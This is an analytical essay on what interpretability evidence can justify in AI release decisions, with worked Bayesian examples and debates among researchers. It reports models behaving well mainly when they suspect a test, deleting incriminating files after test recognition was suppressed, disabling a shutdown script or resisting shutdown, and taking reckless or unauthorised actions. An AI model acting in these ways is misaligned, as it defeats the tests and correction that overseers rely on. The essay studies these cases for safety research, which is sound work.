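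Douglas denies that simplicity and scope are reasons to believe an explanation. She compares two explanations of a recent rise in global temperature. "Something about the planet is changing" is almost certainly true but not very helpful. The claim that greenhouse gases are trapping heat is more likely to be false, but it is much more informative and gives scientists far more to test. Douglas thinks we should prefer such explanations for this reason. Their virtues are "indicators of good bets for further research", and the evidence has to come from the tests.

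Superposition is a good example of her worry. It explained many messy observations with a single elegant principle, but if Cammarata is right, the true explanation of InceptionV1's messy neurons was mostly design faults and weak tools.

The two views overlap more than this suggests. One of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues is fruitfulness, which they define as success on data not used to build the explanation. Douglas would count that as evidence too, because it is successful prediction. And the overfitting risk Hitchcock and Sober described is a good reason to prefer simpler curves.

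In interpretability, however, researchers don't agree on how to measure simplicity. Suppose one autoencoder describes a model's activity with 300 active features out of 34 million, and another does equally well with 350 out of 1 million. The first is simpler if we count active features. But identifying each feature takes about 25 bits in the first autoencoder and 20 in the second, so the second is simpler if we count the bits needed to list the active features, about 7,000 compared with 7,500. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right measure is an open question. Until researchers settle it, Douglas's view is the safer one to act on.

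### The six substitutes compared

| Evidence | Does it involve a prediction? | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful intervention | Yes, about the effect of a change | The part affects the behaviour on inputs like those tested | The effect may be too broad, inconsistent, or just as likely on another explanation |
| Finding a planted answer blind | Yes, about something other people already know | The method finds flaws of this kind at a known rate | Natural flaws may be harder to find |
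| Mathematical proof | Yes, a guaranteed minimum accuracy on a defined set of inputs | The model is at least this accurate on those inputs | The rare failures it allows may be the important ones |
| Control | No, it tests the method | The method doesn't give the same results when there is nothing to find | An explanation can still be wrong after the method passes |
| Agreement between independent methods | Not necessarily, since both results may already be known | Explanations that fit only one of the results are less likely | The methods may share a false assumption |
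| Simplicity and unification | No | The explanation is worth testing | Simple, unifying explanations can be false |

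## What a decision about an AI system needs to know

After training a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it, delay it or restrict what it can do. Evidence about the model's internals matters to this decision only if it could change the choice. To do that, the evidence has to make some possible flaw more or less probable, but it doesn't have to predict anything the model will do.

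### Release or delay

Suppose a new model may have a serious flaw, such as a tendency to deceive users. Releasing a flawed model would cost 20 units, counting all the harm it would do, while releasing a sound one would cost nothing. Delay costs 1 unit and gives the developer time to remove the flaw if there is one. If $p$ is the probability of a flaw, the expected cost of releasing now is $20p$. The developer should therefore delay if

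$$20p > 1$$

or in other words if the chance of a flaw is above 5%.

After ordinary testing, the developer puts this chance at 4%. Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.8, less than the loss from delay, so the developer should release. Then a researcher finds something inside the model, perhaps an active deception feature, that is three times as likely to turn up if the model has the flaw as if it doesn't. The odds of a flaw were 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. By Bayes' theorem, the finding triples them to 1 to 8, a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. Releasing now has an expected loss of about 2.2, so the developer should delay.

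The finding reverses which decision is right, even though it doesn't show when or how the model would deceive someone. It is probably a false alarm, since there is still an 89% chance that the model is sound. Similarly, an earthquake hazard rate can justify building a stronger school without giving the date of an earthquake.

The same finding would not change what some other developers should do. If testing had left a 1% chance of a flaw, the developer should still release, because the finding would raise that chance only to about 3%. If testing had left a 10% chance, the developer should delay with or without the finding.

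The developer can also work out whether it is worth looking inside the model at all. Suppose the finding turns up in 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. The chance that it turns up is then $0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.2$, or 21.6%. If the developer delays whenever it does and releases otherwise, the expected cost is

$$0.216 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.4 \times 20 = 0.536$$

where the first term is the cost of the delays and the second is the cost of the flaws that the search misses. Releasing without looking costs 0.8, so the search is worth up to 0.264 units, or about a quarter of the cost of a delay. A search that couldn't change the decision would be worth nothing to this developer, however much researchers learned from it.

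### Where does the factor of three come from?

The example assumes the figure that is hardest to establish, "three times as likely." That figure compares how often the finding turns up in flawed models and in sound ones, and nobody can learn this by examining a single model. It has to come from the method's track record, so Lee and colleagues' demand for predictions now applies to the method.

This objection is correct, but meeting it takes much less than a behavioural forecast. The method has to predict a rate, and researchers can test that on models whose flaws they already know. Suppose they try it on 50 models with a planted flaw and 50 without, and it flags 30 of the flawed models and 10 of the sound ones. It then flags flawed models three times as often as sound ones. Flagging six of ten flawed models and two of ten sound ones would give the same ratio, but much less reliably, because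 picking eight of those 20 models at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

The developer doesn't need to know the factor exactly, because any factor above about 1.26 raises the chance of a flaw from 4% to more than 5%. If the method is only half as good as its record suggests, with a factor of 1.5, the chance becomes about 6% and the developer should still delay. But planted flaws may be a poor guide to natural ones. If the method can't detect natural flaws at all, the true factor is 1 and the finding is no reason to delay.

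An internal finding can also be useful without a track record if testers use it only to decide where to look. For example, if a supposed deception feature is active mainly in conversations about money, testers can write more test conversations about money. If the model lies in them, testers can act on the lie whether or not the feature's label was right.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

One clear example is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives users. Researchers can search anywhere for an example, using a method that works only occasionally, and confirm what they find by reading what the model wrote. To show that a model never deceives users, they would need to cover every situation in which it might.

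In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says researchers have focused too much on the second aim. They hoped to reverse-engineer a model so fully that they could "say for sure there's no deception there". Nanda thinks this is too narrow a way for the field to be useful.

The higher the stakes, the harder it is to rule out a flaw. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would cost 2,000 units instead of 20. The developer should then release only if the chance of a flaw is below 0.05%. If it is 4% before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing is reassuring enough only if

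$$\frac{0.04\,(1-d)}{0.04\,(1-d) + 0.96} < 0.0005$$

where $d$ is the share of flaws that the search detects. This requires a $d$ of about 98.8%. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments succeeded in 58% of attempts, and those flaws were planted.

Ordinary tests have a similar limit. If a model misbehaves in 3% of situations of a certain kind, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 tests of that kind will find no misbehavior.

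Nanda describes another decision that doesn't depend on ruling anything out. Suppose a developer catches a model putting a major security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The cause might be sabotage or confusion. Nanda expects that nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Researchers would be explaining a past event, like the engineers studying the collapsed bridge. The developer needs the explanation because retraining a model that was only confused could waste months, and clearer instructions wouldn't prevent deliberate sabotage.

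### What Anthropic learned about Claude Sonnet 4.5

A real decision of this kind came up in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to zero. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes how researchers investigated this result.

One set of tests put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented situations where it could do something wrong, such as delete evidence. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation might be a test. It might have behaved well only because it thought someone was checking.

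The researchers picked 14 directions in the model's internal activity that might be involved in recognising tests. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They made the other four by comparing the model's activity on pairs of prompts, for example one saying that the AI was undergoing testing and one saying that it was having a conversation. They then subtracted each direction in turn:

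| Model | Misaligned actions in the 100 situations |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| With a random feature subtracted (ten tried) | 0% |
| With a test-related direction subtracted (14 tried) | 0% to 9%, mostly 5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model | about 11% |

In one situation, the model worked for a company that had been sharing trade secrets with students, and it could delete the incriminating files before an inspection. The unaltered model refused and wrote that deleting them would be deceptive. After the researchers subtracted the direction for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unaltered model hadn't mentioned a test, so it may have recognised some tests without mentioning them.

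The random features are an important control because they show that the misbehaviour wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model. But the researchers matched the random features' strength only to that of the other features, not to that of the four directions made from pairs of prompts. They also adjusted the strengths to get the largest visible effect without garbling the text. The widely cited figure of 8% is therefore close to the best result out of 14 attempts, and a typical direction had a smaller effect. Some directions may also have mixed test recognition with ethical restraint, which Anthropic thought unlikely but couldn't rule out.

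The effect also varied between tests. Subtracting the directions led the model to misbehave in at most a few of 50 situations where it could sabotage research, and never in a test about financial crimes.

These directions would have been no use for forecasting behaviour. The researchers checked whether the activity of four test-related features could separate bad responses from good ones in a set of 1,000 from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, it did so only slightly better than chance.

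Still, Anthropic concluded from the experiment that the model behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested, and called for more realistic tests. The company released the model anyway. The release seems consistent with that conclusion, since even the altered model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4, which was already in use. The finding made a problem more likely, but apparently not likely enough to justify a delay.

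Outside testers had similar doubts without looking inside the model. One of them, Apollo Research, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). The model often said it might be in a test, so anyone reading its answers could have suspected this. The internal experiment added a rough estimate of how much difference that awareness made.

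### Gemini and the shutdown script

Researchers can sometimes find out why a model did something without looking inside it. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes seemed to resist being switched off. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer. It received a message that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

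This looks like self-preservation, which would be alarming. The team started with the easiest method, reading the reasoning the model had written before acting. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. If confusion was the cause, clearer instructions should fix the behavior. When the team told the model that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, it always complied.

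The team had to make a prediction and test it, but didn't need to examine the model's internals. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts, so the change in behaviour is much better evidence than the reasoning alone. A developer in this position should rewrite the instructions, which is far cheaper than retraining the model. But the explanation may not apply to other models. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.

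### Internal evidence in Anthropic's 2026 releases

By 2026, Anthropic was routinely using internal evidence, most directly to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a probe that reads Fable 5.1's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, taking the probe's result into account. The probe influences a huge number of decisions, though it explains almost nothing about how the model works.

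Anthropic also uses internal evidence to interpret bad behaviour. Its researchers collected transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. An AI investigator studied them with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Some suggested that the model knew it was making something up, or knew it was breaking a rule while it described its actions as routine. Others suggested that the model recognised a test, though it didn't say so and still behaved well.

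Sometimes the model seemed to think that its surroundings were fake and took an unauthorised action for that reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, behaved better when it recognised a test. So a developer who learns only that a model can recognise tests doesn't know whether the test results make it look better or worse than it is.

Anthropic had seen similar things in earlier models and didn't regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment. But the investigator mostly studied transcripts already under suspicion, so it was unlikely to find problems that the monitoring had missed. The translations may also be wrong, because the tool's developers warn that it can describe things that aren't present in the activity.

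Anthropic reported related findings about two other models in June 2026. It wrote that when Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions to complete a user's task, the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects of this on the model's behaviour.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, not because of anything described above, and it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

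Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. They are based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. None of the four is a prediction of a specific act. Together they are stronger than any one of them, but perhaps not by much, because they may share a weakness. For example, if Anthropic's assessments miss some kind of misalignment, Anthropic probably missed it in earlier models too.

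Nobody has a formula for combining such arguments into a rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls these ratings "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. The example with losses of 20 and 1 is much simpler than any real release, where people disagree about both the losses and the probabilities.

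### Should researchers start with a task?

If developers can act only on methods with a track record, interpretability researchers may need to choose their projects differently. Nanda's team wants them to start with a proxy task, a stand-in for their ultimate aim that they can measure on today's models. For example, if the aim is to stop future models from recognising tests, the proxy task might be to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising them.

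The team came to this view after spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It tried to make them approximate a model's activity more closely, but Nanda says he learned little in the first half of the year because nobody knew what a closer approximation would let them do. Practical tasks were more informative, showing that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept researchers had already identified.

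Critics worry that researchers will drop work that leads to real understanding if it doesn't beat simple methods on some task. Nanda's team replies that the task can be to test a prediction. If researchers think they understand something, they can say what should happen when they alter part of the model, and then find out. This is close to what Douglas requires of explanations, so requiring this doesn't exclude research done for the sake of understanding. A task can also be a bad substitute for the real aim. A lie detector might get a perfect score by flagging the cases where a model writes "I should lie now", and then miss every model that lies without writing this. Nanda's team accepts this danger and advises researchers to keep checking their tasks against the aim.

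The schedule is harder to defend. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether an approach shows promise, but at 6.6 generations a day, the first of Blount and colleagues' replays of bacterial evolution must have taken about a year and a half. The team does allow more time for research that is slow by nature, and after two weeks it reconsiders an approach without necessarily giving it up.

Jack Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, prefers to explore first. His team picks an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and other methods until it works out what is going on. He finds measurable tasks useful for checking the final result, but not much help before then. The best argument for his approach is that people can't design a good task for something they haven't noticed.

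However, exploring means trying many ideas, and some will seem to work by luck, as with the 20 hypotheses tested on the same data. So the final check has to use new cases. Nanda's team agrees that Lindsey's team has been unusually successful, but thinks it has advantages most researchers lack.

Richard Ngo objects to asking how research will be useful. He argues that the most important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted what they would lead to. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Ngo fears that a generation of AI safety researchers has settled for small improvements and forgotten that a deep understanding of intelligence is possible.

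One reply is that curiosity also helped create powerful AI and the danger that came with it. Ngo answers that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and easily measured results. He admits that such a story is easy to fit to the past, so he suggests testing it by checking whether many researchers at first avoided deep learning because it didn't explain how thinking works, as his account predicts. Ngo hadn't looked this up, so it is a novel prediction about the past, like the ones palaeontologists make about fossils.

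Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle this, since they leave out the curious people who discovered nothing important. Ngo may well be right about how great discoveries happen, but a developer deciding on a release next month can only use methods that already exist.

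### Hendrycks's case against the field

Dan Hendrycks thinks mechanistic interpretability deserves much less money and attention. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They add that a large model, which takes up terabytes, probably wouldn't need to be so large if researchers could accurately describe its behaviour in a paragraph. A short description has to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

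They also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, that handled a single task. Those parts explained the model's performance less well when the team slightly changed the task's format.

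The argument about rare cases is a strong objection to proving a model safe with a short explanation, but a much weaker one to using interpretability to find problems, because a researcher who finds one dangerous tendency doesn't need to describe the rest of the model. A short explanation of a complicated system can also be very useful. For example, a few sentences about how the 6502 chip fetches instructions and adds numbers explain more about it than a list of its 3,510 transistors.

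In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". The Sonnet 4.5 experiment later that year is a fair counterexample, but it only partly helps the field's defenders. The researchers subtracted directions from the model's overall activity without tracing any circuits, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead. They want researchers to study patterns across many neurons and use them to make models more honest or harder to misuse, without working out the underlying mechanism. Nanda similarly says that the ambition to reach a near-complete understanding of the model contributed nothing to this result.

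Their own approach also needs a track record, because studying a model at a higher level doesn't guarantee that the label on a direction is right. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models confessed to things they hadn't done.

### Lithium and anaesthesia

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder and put patients to sleep with anaesthetics, though scientists still can't fully explain how these drugs work. Employers also trust pilots and surgeons because of how they perform, not because of brain scans. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* uses these examples to argue that people hold AI to a double standard when they insist on understanding its mechanisms before trusting it.

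A decision can be reasonable even when the mechanism is unknown. A doctor can learn from trials how often lithium prevents relapses and how often it does harm, and can measure its level in a patient's blood. This is enough to decide whether to prescribe it, even if the patient would like to know why it works.

But these trials are informative because the patients in them resemble the patients who will take the drug later, and because lithium doesn't act differently when someone is watching. An AI model might behave differently when it is watched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100 situations, but nobody knew whether it would do the same when it didn't suspect a test. Altering the model's internal activity helped answer that question, which another 1,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't have done.

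The comparison with pilots and surgeons is closer, because people also behave better when they know an examiner is present. Employers deal with this through references, supervision and long experience of how people behave when nobody is checking. Developers have much less experience with each new model. A new model may also talk to millions of people within days, while a new surgeon treats one patient at a time, so the model's mistakes can spread before anyone notices them.

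The paper's proposed Predictive Understanding Benchmark avoids most of this objection, because it scores predictions about unfamiliar conditions and doesn't treat a model's good behaviour so far as enough reason to trust it. A developer could use these scores to decide how much weight to give a method's findings, though the scores would be most useful if the model couldn't recognise some of the tests.
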